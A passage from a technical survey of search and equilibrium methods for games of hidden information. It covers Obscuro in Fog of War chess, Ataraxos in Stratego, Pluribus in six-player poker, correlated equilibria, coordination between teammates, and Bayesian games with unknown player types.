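4. It runs predictive CFR+ while other processor threads extend the tree. In each extension, one player tries out new moves while the other follows the current strategy, and then they swap roles. Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine, evaluates the new positions.
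5. When time runs out, it chooses a move from the latest strategy. It randomises among at most three moves, and only if the strategy appears to guarantee at least the value it expected before the turn. Otherwise it plays the most probable move.

Some randomness is essential, because an opponent who could predict every move would know where all the pieces were and would in effect be playing ordinary chess. Randomness also makes bluffs possible. In one game, Obscuro captured on a defended square with an unprotected bishop. Black could not safely recapture, because White's queen might have been protecting the bishop. But too much randomness is harmful, because the search stops before the strategy has settled, and the strategy may still give some probability to poor moves.

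With five seconds per move, the tree contained about 1.07 million nodes on average and reached 10.7 half-moves ahead. Obscuro ran on a six-core desktop computer for its matches against people. It won 97 of 100 completed games against players with a wide range of ratings, and then beat the top-ranked player 16–4. That player had a night between the first ten games and the last ten to look for weaknesses. If the two had been equally strong, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would have been about 1.2%.

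Zhang and Sandholm also had Obscuro play against versions of itself with one component removed or replaced. A draw counts as half a point.

| Change to the opponent | Full Obscuro's score |
|---|---|
| Simple evaluation based on material and visible squares | 81.9% |
| Fewer limits on randomisation | 70.2% |
| Own strategy fixed where only the opponent considers a position possible | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when extending the tree | 53.3% |
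| Equal weights on the opponent's possible information in the gadget game | 53.3% |

The chess engine and the limits on randomisation made the biggest differences. The search still matters, since Obscuro with the simple evaluation scored 55.0% against the previous best program. Doubling Obscuro's thinking time from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second gave it a score of 56.4% against the version with less time, but doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds gave only 52.3%.

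### Generating likely positions with a network

Obscuro's first step, listing every possible position, is impossible in Stratego, where the list would contain over 10³³ arrangements at the start of the game. DeepMind (2022) judged that game-tree search would not scale well enough for Stratego, and its program DeepNash played without it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which searches during play but considers only a small sample of arrangements.

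Ataraxos first learns by self-play. One network arranges the pieces, and another chooses moves and predicts the result. Training uses regularisation like that of magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the strategy being learned towards a reference strategy. The pull is strong and the updates are large at first, and both decrease later.

A third network, the belief network, then learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on self-play games, where both what each player could see and the true hidden pieces are available. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can generate a complete arrangement without listing the alternatives.

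To choose a move, Ataraxos follows these steps:

1. Use the belief network to generate about 1,000/n arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, where n is the number of legal moves.
2. Try each legal move with each arrangement, then continue for 39 more moves, with the move network playing both sides.
3. Average the network's predicted results to get a value q(a) for each move a, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1.
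4. Update the strategy once and pick a move at random from the result.

The update is

π(a) ∝ (e^(q(a)) × ρ(a)^α × π₀(a)^β)^(1/(α+β))

where π₀ is the move network's strategy, and ρ is a reference strategy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its moves. This is the magnetic mirror descent formula with β in place of 1/η. Ataraxos uses α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. If π₀ and ρ each give two moves equal probability and one move's value is higher by 0.01, the update chooses the better move 61% of the time. With a difference of 0.05, it does so 91% of the time.

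### Why one update can work without public belief states

Suppose a learning rule improves a strategy when a program applies it at every information set. The program can instead apply the rule during play, only at the decisions it reaches, and it will play exactly as if it had updated the whole strategy. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) uses this equivalence to turn learning rules into search methods. The search has the same theoretical properties as the learning rule, and it needs only the values of the current actions, not a public belief state.

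In the paper's tests, this kind of search did better than methods based on public belief states in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It also reduced approximate exploitability in abrupt dark Hex and phantom noughts and crosses.

The left-or-right game shows why starting the update from a trained strategy matters. A search based on player two's beliefs alone cannot find her equilibrium mixture. But if the network has already learned to name left a third of the time, the update barely changes that probability, because left and right have equal values. With Ataraxos's settings and an even split as the reference, it would rise from 33.3% to 34.7%.

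Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributes in Stratego. The table uses Elo ratings, where a 100-point advantage means an expected score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | 2095 | 0.004 |
| Full search | 2218 | 1.26 |
| 200 playouts of 10 moves | 2169 | 0.26 |
| No pull towards the reference | 2174 | 1.26 |
| Hidden pieces generated as if the opponent played at random | 2148 | 1.07 |
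| No pull towards the network's strategy | 1733 | 1.26 |

The full search is 123 points stronger than the network alone, which means it scores about 67% against it. Without the pull towards the network's strategy, the search would choose the higher-valued of two moves 99% of the time even if their values differed by only 0.01. Sokota and colleagues explain that such a search exploits quirks in the simulated opponent that real opponents don't share.

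Learned beliefs added about 70 points, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap slightly. The gain is much larger than the one Morenville and Piette found from adding probabilities in their small version of Stratego. One likely reason is that the belief network learns from how players behave, which Morenville and Piette did not include in their estimates.

### The Stratego match and other games

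Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He also received a bonus for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

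Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. DeepMind reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on the Stratego website Gravon, but Sokota and colleagues say that most of the site's players had left by then and that DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer.

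Sokota and colleagues applied the same approach to three other games. In Barrage Stratego, each player has eight pieces instead of 40. In Hanabi, the players work together, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. In dou dizhu, two players who cannot see each other's cards play as a team against a third.

| Game and measure | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage Stratego, 50 games against Niemeijer | 26 wins, 21 losses, 3 draws | 31 wins, 14 losses, 5 draws |
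| Hanabi with two players, average score out of 25 | 24.45 | 24.65 |
| Hanabi with two players, perfect games | 70% | 78% |
| Hanabi with five players, average score out of 25 | 23.49 | 24.41 |
| Hanabi with five players, perfect games | 27% | 58% |
| Dou dizhu, average score against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |

In Barrage, the network without search also beat the players ranked third and fourth in the world. Niemeijer was ranked first. The improvement between his two series could be due to chance, although he had the advantage of knowing the program's style by the second. The Hanabi results are averages over 10,000 games and set records for every number of players from two to five. Search helped most with five players, where it more than doubled the share of perfect games. In dou dizhu, the search version also beat the network alone, by an average of 0.107 points.

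### What each approach needs and where it fails

| | Obscuro | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the game | Rules, and a way to list every position that fits the observations | A very fast simulator, which ran 208 billion moves in training |
| Evaluation of positions | An existing chess engine | A network trained by self-play |
| Preparation | No training of its own | 16 GPUs for a week, then four GPUs for four days |
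| Memory during play | Grows with the number of possible positions | Doesn't depend on the number of possible positions |
| Benefit from more time | Continues, but diminishes | Limited to what one update can achieve |
| Guarantee | Average strategy approaches equilibrium if the search covers the whole game without the cut | Shares the learning rule's properties if the value estimates are accurate |

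Neither guarantee covers Obscuro as it plays, because it applies the cut, stops early and uses its latest strategy instead of the average. It also gives each unfinished position a single value from an engine that assumes both players can see the board. This is the error described in the altered rock-paper-scissors game. Searching further ahead delays this error but doesn't remove it. Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the evaluation or letting the opponent choose among several continuations. Obscuro would also fail in a game where the list of positions did not fit in memory, or where no strong evaluation was available.

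Ataraxos can go wrong when its opponent plays very differently from it. The belief network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so it may misjudge what an unusual move reveals. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of this network during training to make it less dependent on familiar patterns. The playouts also assume that the opponent will keep playing like the move network. To get more from longer searches, Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving.

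These match results, like those of the Generals.io program, do not measure exploitability. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, far fewer than a program trained to exploit it could play.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Sandholm call Fog of War chess the largest turn-based zero-sum game, by amount of hidden information, in which a program has reached superhuman performance. They also call it the largest zero-sum game in which search designed for hidden information has succeeded. The Stratego result contradicts both claims. A player's 16 chess pieces would have only about 3 × 10²² arrangements even if they could stand on any of the 64 squares, while Stratego has over 10³³. Obscuro's achievement is narrower but still important, because it approximates an equilibrium for part of the game during play, while Ataraxos makes a single improvement to a strategy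 it has already learned.

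## Games with teammates, several opponents or partly shared interests

Most of the programs described so far faced one opponent who wanted the opposite result. In those games an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player computes. Both properties may not hold when a game has more than two players or the players' interests partly coincide.

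### When equilibrium strategies do not fit together

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to yield or to dare. The table lists player one's payoff first.

| Player one's choice | Player two yields | Player two dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields. In a third, each dares with probability 1/3, and both choices earn 14/3, or about 4.67, on average. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which she dares and the other yields, but if both dare, both get 0, as happens when each member of the couple choosing between a film and a football match plays for her or his preferred equilibrium. Against someone who always dares, a driver using the mixed strategy earns only 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 on average, less than the 2 guaranteed by always yielding.

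Playing for the best guarantee isn't satisfactory either, because it means yielding even to drivers who would have yielded to you. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) object in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* that, with several players, it assumes all the others are colluding against you.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) attributes failures to cooperate to greed in Chicken and to fear in Stag Hunt. Suppose two hunters in Stag Hunt get 4 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. If CFR starts with random choices, hunting the stag is worth 2 on average and hunting hares is worth 3, so both players switch to hares in the second iteration and never switch back. Each then gets 1 less than in the stag equilibrium, but a test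 for profitable deviations doesn't detect this loss because neither player can gain by switching alone.

Baumann trained an extra agent to use rewards and penalties to steer two learners towards cooperation. In some games, the learners kept cooperating after the agent stopped intervening. One would expect this in Stag Hunt, where neither hunter gains by switching once both hunt the stag.

With three players, even in a zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can get less than the equilibrium payoff if the others change theirs. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example. Ann can relax or defend, while Ben and Cat each attack either Ann or each other. Each attack on Ann wins 1 from her if she relaxes. If Ben attacks Ann while Cat attacks Ben, he also loses 1 to Cat, and the same holds with their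 roles reversed. It is an equilibrium for Ann to relax while Ben and Cat attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If only Ben switches to attacking Ann, he wins 1 from her but loses 1 to Cat, so he gains nothing. But an equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing strategy at a time. If Ben and Cat both switch to attacking Ann, they win 1 each and she loses 2.

Some equilibrium strategies are safer than others. In the family of equilibria that Szafron and colleagues found for three-player Kuhn poker, player two always loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. If she and player three use strategies from different equilibria, her loss can rise to 1/32. She can prevent the extra loss by betting equally often with her two lowest cards after a check, as long as the other players also choose strategies from this family.

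Finding an equilibrium is also harder. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding one in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), point out that three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because adding a dummy player who absorbs the others' gains and losses turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game.

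### What CFR achieves

CFR still keeps each player's regret low in these games, since that part of the proof doesn't depend on the payoffs summing to zero. Low regret means that if a mediator picked one past iteration at random and told all the players to use their strategies from it, no player would do much better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. A joint distribution of strategies with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

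Coarse correlated equilibrium can be a weak requirement, because it only rules out gains from committing to one option before hearing the mediator's recommendation. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they meet, and each can go to a café, walk to a park or take a taxi to the park for 0.1. A mediator flips a coin and sends both to the café on heads and both to the park by taxi on tails. Each friend averages 0.95 by obeying, but at most 0.5 by committing to one option in advance, since they would then meet only half the time. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a friend told to take the taxi would rather walk.

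It also doesn't specify what either friend should do without the mediator. If each independently goes to the café or takes the taxi with equal probability, they meet half the time and average 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from always walking to the park.

CFR has the same problem because it normally outputs a separate average strategy for each player. *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two players switch between left and right together. Each earns 1 every round and has no regret. If they use their average strategies independently, each earns only 3/4, although always choosing left would earn 1. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) states that CFR converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which holds for the joint record of play but not necessarily for the separate averages.

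Celli and colleagues therefore changed what the algorithm records. CFR-S samples a complete plan for each player in every iteration and counts how often each combination of plans occurs. CFR-Jr converts each iteration's strategies into probabilities over complete plans and averages the resulting joint distributions, which made it much faster in their tests.

### Recommendations that players want to follow

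In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying her own recommendation if the other players obey theirs. In Chicken, the mediator could choose with equal probability between telling both drivers to yield, telling only the first to dare and telling only the second to dare. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. She obeys because yielding earns her an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while daring earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, so she obeys too, earning 7 rather than 6. Each driver averages 5, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

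Games with several moves complicate this, because a recommendation for a later move can reveal something about the other players. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator chooses recommendations for all information sets at the start, but a player hears each one only when she reaches that information set, and she receives no more if she disobeys. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) shows how players can learn such an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T games, and the computation per game grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree.

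*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) describes an earlier CFR variant, ICFR, that draws a complete plan for each player from the first decision onwards. ICFR minimises internal regret at information sets the plan can reach and ordinary regret at the others. Internal regret is the gain a player would have made by replacing one action with another every time they chose the first. For example, the friend who takes the taxi has an internal regret of 0.1 for not walking.

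| Equilibrium | What a player cannot gain by doing | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | Ignoring the mediator from the start | CFR-S or CFR-Jr |
| Extensive-form correlated | Following recommendations up to some point and then ignoring them | ICFR or Farina and colleagues' method |
| Correlated | Changing her complete plan after seeing all of it | Learning can take exponentially long |

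Morrill and colleagues compare the players to drivers following directions. Plain CFR protects against one deviation, in which a driver ignores the directions until she reaches some part of the city and follows them from there. Morrill and colleagues also prove that no efficiently computable equilibrium of this kind covers all the others, so the best choice depends on which mistakes matter in the game.

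*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) explains the last row of the table. It proves that in games with several moves, any learner that guarantees high accuracy against every possible change of plan may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the strategy. For a broader class of games, it also shows that computing even an approximate correlated equilibrium of manageable size is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Researchers don't yet know whether a method other than learning could quickly compute one for a game tree.

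### Pluribus and six-player poker

Because of these problems, Brown and Sandholm aimed for their 2019 program Pluribus to beat elite players consistently at six-player no-limit hold'em, rather than to find any particular equilibrium.

Pluribus computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR in eight days on a 64-core server, for about $144 at cloud-computing prices. It followed the blueprint for most of the first betting round and then searched during play, considering between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. The search was depth-limited like Modicum's, but with six players neither the search nor the blueprint was guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

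Pluribus played poker professionals in two formats, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked. In one, 13 professionals who had each won over $1 million took turns playing Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. Players kept the same alias throughout, so opponents could study their habits, and $50,000 in prize money depended on their results. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus.

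Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the first format, after an adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 25. A program that only broke even would do this well about 3% of the time. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives margins of 32 thousandths for the second format and 25 thousandths against Ferguson. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a slightly lower rate than Libratus or DeepStack, but players fold more often at a six-player table, so the margins aren't directly comparable. The second format gave a human more chances to find a weakness, since Pluribus occupied every other seat and never adapted, but 5,000 hands is a small sample for testing a strategy this large.

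### Why poker may suit self-play

MacQueen and Wright suggest that skilled poker players mostly reach situations that resemble a set of separate two-player contests. They study games in which each player's payoff is the sum of her results in two-player, constant-sum contests. In these games, the players' separate average strategies from CFR approach a Nash equilibrium.

That alone doesn't protect a player, because the game with Ann, Ben and Cat has this structure. Ann's strategy is part of an equilibrium of the whole game, but relaxing is a mistake in her separate contest with Ben. A second condition is therefore that each pair's strategies are also close to equilibrium in their own contest. If γ measures the largest gain available in any of these contests and δ measures how far the real payoffs are from a sum of contests, then with n players, changes in the others' strategies can cost a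 player at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

MacQueen and Wright tested this on three-player Leduc poker by running CFR+ from different random starting strategies. Averaged over 30 repetitions, γ was 0.004 and δ was 0.009, giving a bound of about 0.026 per hand. The bounds were on average 2.5 times the largest losses measured when strategies from different runs played each other. In a toy version of Hanabi, γ and δ were much higher. Full hold'em is too large for this test, so the explanation of Pluribus's success remains a conjecture. The Leduc result also covers only opponents who learned in the same way, not ones who deliberately team up against a player.

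Re-solving during play adds another risk. With two players, whatever the opponent gains from a bad update is the program's loss, but with three, an update can transfer winnings from one opponent to another. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* provides a way to check an update before using it. If the gap is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy, then

new gap ≤ old gap + A + Θ + ΣM + ε

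Here A is what the program could have gained in the subgame against the blueprint, and ε is how far the update falls short of that gain. M is how much an opponent can earn in the subgame, above its blueprint value, by best responding to the update, and the sum covers all opponents. Θ limits how much the players' total winnings can change, and is zero in poker if the house takes no cut.

In three-player poker, unchecked re-solving raised the gap beyond a small tolerance in 80% of updates in Kuhn and 12% in Leduc. The standard gadget game reduced these rates to 29% and 2%. Keeping the blueprint whenever the bound was too high prevented every harmful update. In Leduc, this rule accepted 86% of the gadget's updates, so it also rejected some harmless ones, about 12% of the total. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took 27 seconds, while re-solving took 170 minutes. Nobody has shown that the check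 is practical in a game as large as the one Pluribus played.

### Why teammates cannot plan separately

Teammates who share a payoff have no reason to deceive each other, but they may still struggle to coordinate. Suppose Alice sees a card that is red or blue with equal probability. She raises her left or right hand, and Bob, who can't see the card, names its colour. Both get a payoff of 1 if he is right.

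Alice and Bob can score 1 every time by agreeing that her left hand means red and her right hand means blue. But random signals and random guesses also form an equilibrium, with an average score of 0.5. Neither player can improve that score alone, because Bob learns nothing from a random signal, and Alice's choice of hand doesn't matter if Bob ignores it. A program that adjusts one player at a time can therefore get stuck there.

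Planning together before the game avoids this trap, but the players can share only their plans, not what they will later see. Their joint plan can be modelled as a coordinator who sees only public information and tells each player what to do with every possible private hand. If a player has three actions and could hold any one of 52 cards, there are 3⁵² ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ possible sets of instructions for a single decision. The choices for different cards can't be optimised separately, because what teammates can infer from an action depends on which other cards would have led to it.

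The number of complete plans grows even faster as the game gets longer. Suppose each player makes five decisions with two options each, and receives one of two private observations between decisions. A plan must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so each player has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, plans. Two players have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of plans.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in its size (Stenseke, 2023, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*). Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning a fixed number of steps for a team with separate observations is NEXP-complete, even with two players. The problem is therefore among the hardest whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Unlike many hardness results,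 this doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. If the players could immediately share all their observations, the problem would be in a class that most researchers believe is easier.

A team that faces an opponent, as in bridge, can be treated as one player who forgets one partner's cards whenever it is the other partner's turn. If the partners agree in advance on how to randomise together, the game is zero-sum between two sides, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees the team a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does. But the combined player lacks perfect recall, so the standard convergence proof for CFR doesn't apply.

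### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

Hanabi players, who cannot see their own cards, try to build five coloured piles, each from 1 to 5. They can give a limited number of hints, each identifying all of a teammate's cards of one colour or number. A hint can carry more than its literal meaning. A group might agree that a hint pointing to a single card means "play this card now", so the holder can play it safely without knowing both its colour and number. Players can also learn from the hints a teammate chose not to give.

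Self-play programs develop such conventions, and Ataraxos set records in Hanabi when playing with copies of itself. But these conventions can fail with a new partner. In the game with Alice and Bob, one training run may produce the convention "left means red" and another "left means blue". Each program scores 1 with its own copies, but a pair using different conventions scores 0. If both conventions are equally common, pairs of independently trained programs average 0.5, no better than guessing.

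*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* recommends cross-play, which pairs programs from independent training runs. A high self-play score with a low cross-play score suggests that the programs have learned arbitrary conventions.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training programs that can cooperate with a new partner at the first meeting. Other-play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, approaches this problem by removing arbitrary choices. Suppose Alice can also show Bob the card, which lowers their score by 0.1. Programs trained by self-play learn to use hand signals, which score 1 with a familiar partner. Other-play randomly swaps left and right for one of the players during training, so hand signals work only half the time, and the program learns to show the card, which reliably scores 0.9. In Hanabi, other-play also shuffles the colours. The designer has to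 know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and two training runs can still develop different conventions that don't involve those parts.

Off-belief learning, from 2021, instead trains a program to interpret past actions as if a fixed, simple strategy had chosen them. If that strategy is random, the program infers only the literal content of a hint. Repeating the training with the resulting strategy as the new fixed strategy adds conventions in a predictable order, so separate runs tend to produce the same ones.

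Neither method ensures that a program will learn the conventions people use. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy without messages. It did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like players. In 2022, several of DORA's creators helped train a successor, Diplodocus, with a penalty for departing from a strategy that imitated human games. The penalty is much like the magnet in magnetic mirror descent. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating. This is good evidence that human data helps, but Diplomacy is partly competitive, so the result measures more than cooperation.

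Programs may not always need human data to learn to cooperate with people. Kunal Jha and colleagues reported in 2025 that programs trained by self-play on a very large number of different cooperative tasks worked better with people than the competing methods they tested. This training favours more general ways of cooperating, because a convention that suits only one layout is of little use when the layout keeps changing.

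Partly shared interests add the problem of trust. If Alice got 1 whenever Bob said "red", whatever the card was, she would always give the signal for red, and Bob would learn to ignore it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who would make room for another car to cross several lanes, but only if the other driver commits to keep moving and not stay in the first driver's lane. A shared signalling convention is not enough here, because the first driver also needs a reason to believe the signal.

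## Planning when other players' preferences and beliefs are unknown

Two people can miss out on a shared gain just because one doesn't know what the other wants. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problem C and problem D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together, while Column always prefers C. The table lists Row's payoff first.

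| Row's choice | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knows Column's payoffs, she can see that Column earns more from C whatever Row does. She therefore chooses C as well, and both get 1. If she doesn't know them, she has to estimate the probability q that Column will choose C. Her average payoffs are then

C: q − 0.1(1 − q) = 1.1q − 0.1
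D: 1 − q

C is better only if q is above 11/21, or about 0.52. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose either problem, she chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5.

### Turning unknown preferences into hidden cards

Harsanyi's method of treating unknown preferences as hidden information, which he published in 1967 and 1968, has four steps:

1. List the possible types of each player. A type is a label for a player's private preferences and beliefs.
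2. Add a chance move at the start that draws the types with probabilities everyone knows, and show each player only her own type.
3. Let the payoffs depend on the types as well as on the moves.
4. Find an equilibrium of the enlarged game, in which a strategy covers every type a player might have.

Game theorists call the enlarged game a Bayesian game. In the assurance game, Row might allow for a second type of Column who always chooses D. If there is a 0.6 probability that chance draws the type who prefers C, Row's expected payoff is 0.56 from C and 0.4 from D, so she chooses C.

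The method also works for the variant of Kuhn poker in which player two hates being bluffed and values catching a bluff at an extra half chip. Suppose she has this preference with probability 1/2 and ordinary preferences otherwise, and only she knows which.

| | Kuhn poker | With two types of player two |
|---|---|---|
| Possible deals | 6 | 12 |
| Complete plays | 30 | 60 |
| Decision points | 24 | 48 |
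| Player one's information sets | 6 | 6 |
| Player two's information sets | 6 | 12 |

Player one still has six information sets, but each now contains four decision points instead of two, because she cannot see player two's type.

CFR needs two small changes. The reach probabilities must include the probability of the type, and the program must keep a separate payoff for each player, because player one doesn't pay for the extra half chip. Take a bluff-hater with the queen who faces a bet in the first iteration, when everyone chooses at random. Each of the two situations has weight 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/24, so the counterfactual values are

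call: 1/24 × 2.5 + 1/24 × (−2) = 1/48
fold: 1/24 × (−1) + 1/24 × (−1) = −1/12

The current strategy is worth −1/32, so the regret for calling is 1/48 + 1/32 = 5/96. For an ordinary player with the same card, the regret for calling is 4/96.

In equilibrium, player two still has to call with a third of her queens overall, because that makes player one indifferent about bluffing. But now bluff-haters call two times in three, and ordinary players always fold. Player one bluffs twice for every seven honest bets, which keeps the bluff-haters indifferent. If fewer than a third of opponents were bluff-haters, they would always call, ordinary players would sometimes call, and player one would go back to one bluff for every three honest bets. Player one therefore only needs to know whether the share of bluff-haters is above or below a third, not its exact value.

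### What goes wrong in the enlarged game

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also the safest one. With the extra half chip, this is no longer true. Suppose player one bets every king and bluffs with two out of every seven jacks. She loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in equilibrium, but 4/63, about 14% more, if player two folds every queen. Kuhn's original strategy still limits her loss to 1/18, because her own payoffs have not changed. But it is no longer an equilibrium strategy, because every bluff-hater would call with a queen against it, and player one would then do better by never bluffing.

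In games that are not zero-sum, CFR guarantees only that the empirical distribution of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its stronger zero-sum guarantee still holds when players are unsure of the payoffs, provided that one side's gain is always the other's loss and both sides agree on the probabilities of the possible payoffs. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) applies CFR to zero-sum games with uncertain payoffs.

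The number of types also grows quickly. A player whose preferences have ten features, each strong or weak, has 1,024 possible types. Two such players have about a million combinations of types, and any combination can occur with any deal of the cards.

The construction also requires all players to start from the same probabilities and to know that they do. Suppose player one thinks 50% of opponents are bluff-haters, but player two believes that player one's estimate is 10%. An ordinary player two then expects one bluff for every three honest bets, which makes calling with a queen as good as folding. In fact player one makes only two bluffs for every seven honest bets, so each call loses player two an average of 1/9 of a chip more than folding would.

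Zhang, Imani and Lan (2024), in *Modeling Other Players with Bayesian Beliefs for Games with Incomplete Information*, propose a version of CFR that estimates the type probabilities from play. It weights each type's regrets by that type's current probability, which it updates with

P(type | play so far) ∝ P(type) × P(h₁ | type) × P(h₂ | type) × …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the observations. Suppose player one bets a king in the Kuhn example and player two folds. An ordinary player always folds here, but a bluff-hater folds only two times in three, because she calls with most of her queens. The probability that player two is ordinary therefore rises from 50% to 60%.

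Zhang and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed CFR, CFR+ and Deep CFR in Texas hold'em with aggressive, neutral and conservative players. The method assumes that a player's type never changes, and it cannot separate types that behave the same way. For example, if an opponent holds a king, player one cannot learn from that hand whether the opponent is a bluff-hater.

The rules of the game may also be unknown. *Combining Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Information Gain to Solve Extensive Games* (2021) handles this by combining CFR with information gain, a measure of how much an observation reduces uncertainty.

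### Beliefs about beliefs

When players start from different probabilities, each has to consider what the others believe. A player's belief hierarchy consists of her beliefs about the world, her beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end.

A short table can describe an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. In the Kuhn example, suppose player one also has two types, A and B, who disagree about how common bluff-haters are.

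| Type | Payoffs | Belief about the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Player one, type A | Chips | 50% bluff-hater, 50% ordinary |
| Player one, type B | Chips | 10% bluff-hater, 90% ordinary |
| Player two, bluff-hater | Chips, plus half a chip for catching a bluff | 20% type A, 80% type B |
| Player two, ordinary | Chips | 20% type A, 80% type B |

Player two thinks there is a 20% chance that player one assigns a 50% probability to facing a bluff-hater. Both types of player one are certain that player two thinks this, and player two is certain that they are certain. We can read all further beliefs about beliefs from the table in the same way.

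In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that Harsanyi's types can represent any coherent belief hierarchy, meaning one in which a player's beliefs at different levels don't contradict each other. They constructed a space of types that contains every such hierarchy, where each type is a probability distribution over the facts and the other players' types. The full space is infinite, so a program has to work with a small part of it.

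No single chance move could produce the beliefs in the table. Both types of player two expect to meet A and B in the same proportions, so A and B would have to meet bluff-haters equally often. CFR can still run if it calculates each player's values with that player's own probabilities. But players who disagree about the odds can both expect to win, so the game is no longer zero-sum even if they care only about chips.

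### Why many levels of knowledge may not be enough

Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows". In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, even fifty levels are not as good as common knowledge.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna. The world is in state one with probability 0.51 and in state two with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi sees which. In state two, her computer sends Joanna a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, but each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

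The payoffs here are slightly simpler than Rubinstein's. Action A is safe and always earns 0. Action B earns 2 if the state is two and both players choose B, and loses 4 otherwise. It is therefore worth choosing only if the probability of success is at least 2/3. With ε = 0.01, the players reason as follows:

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows the state is one and chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, it received nothing. The probability of state two is then only about 1%, so she chooses A.
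3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either that message or the confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely that the message did, in which case Joanna chooses A. The chance of success is below 1/2, so Lizzi chooses A too.
4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, the same argument applies to her, and so on for any number of messages.

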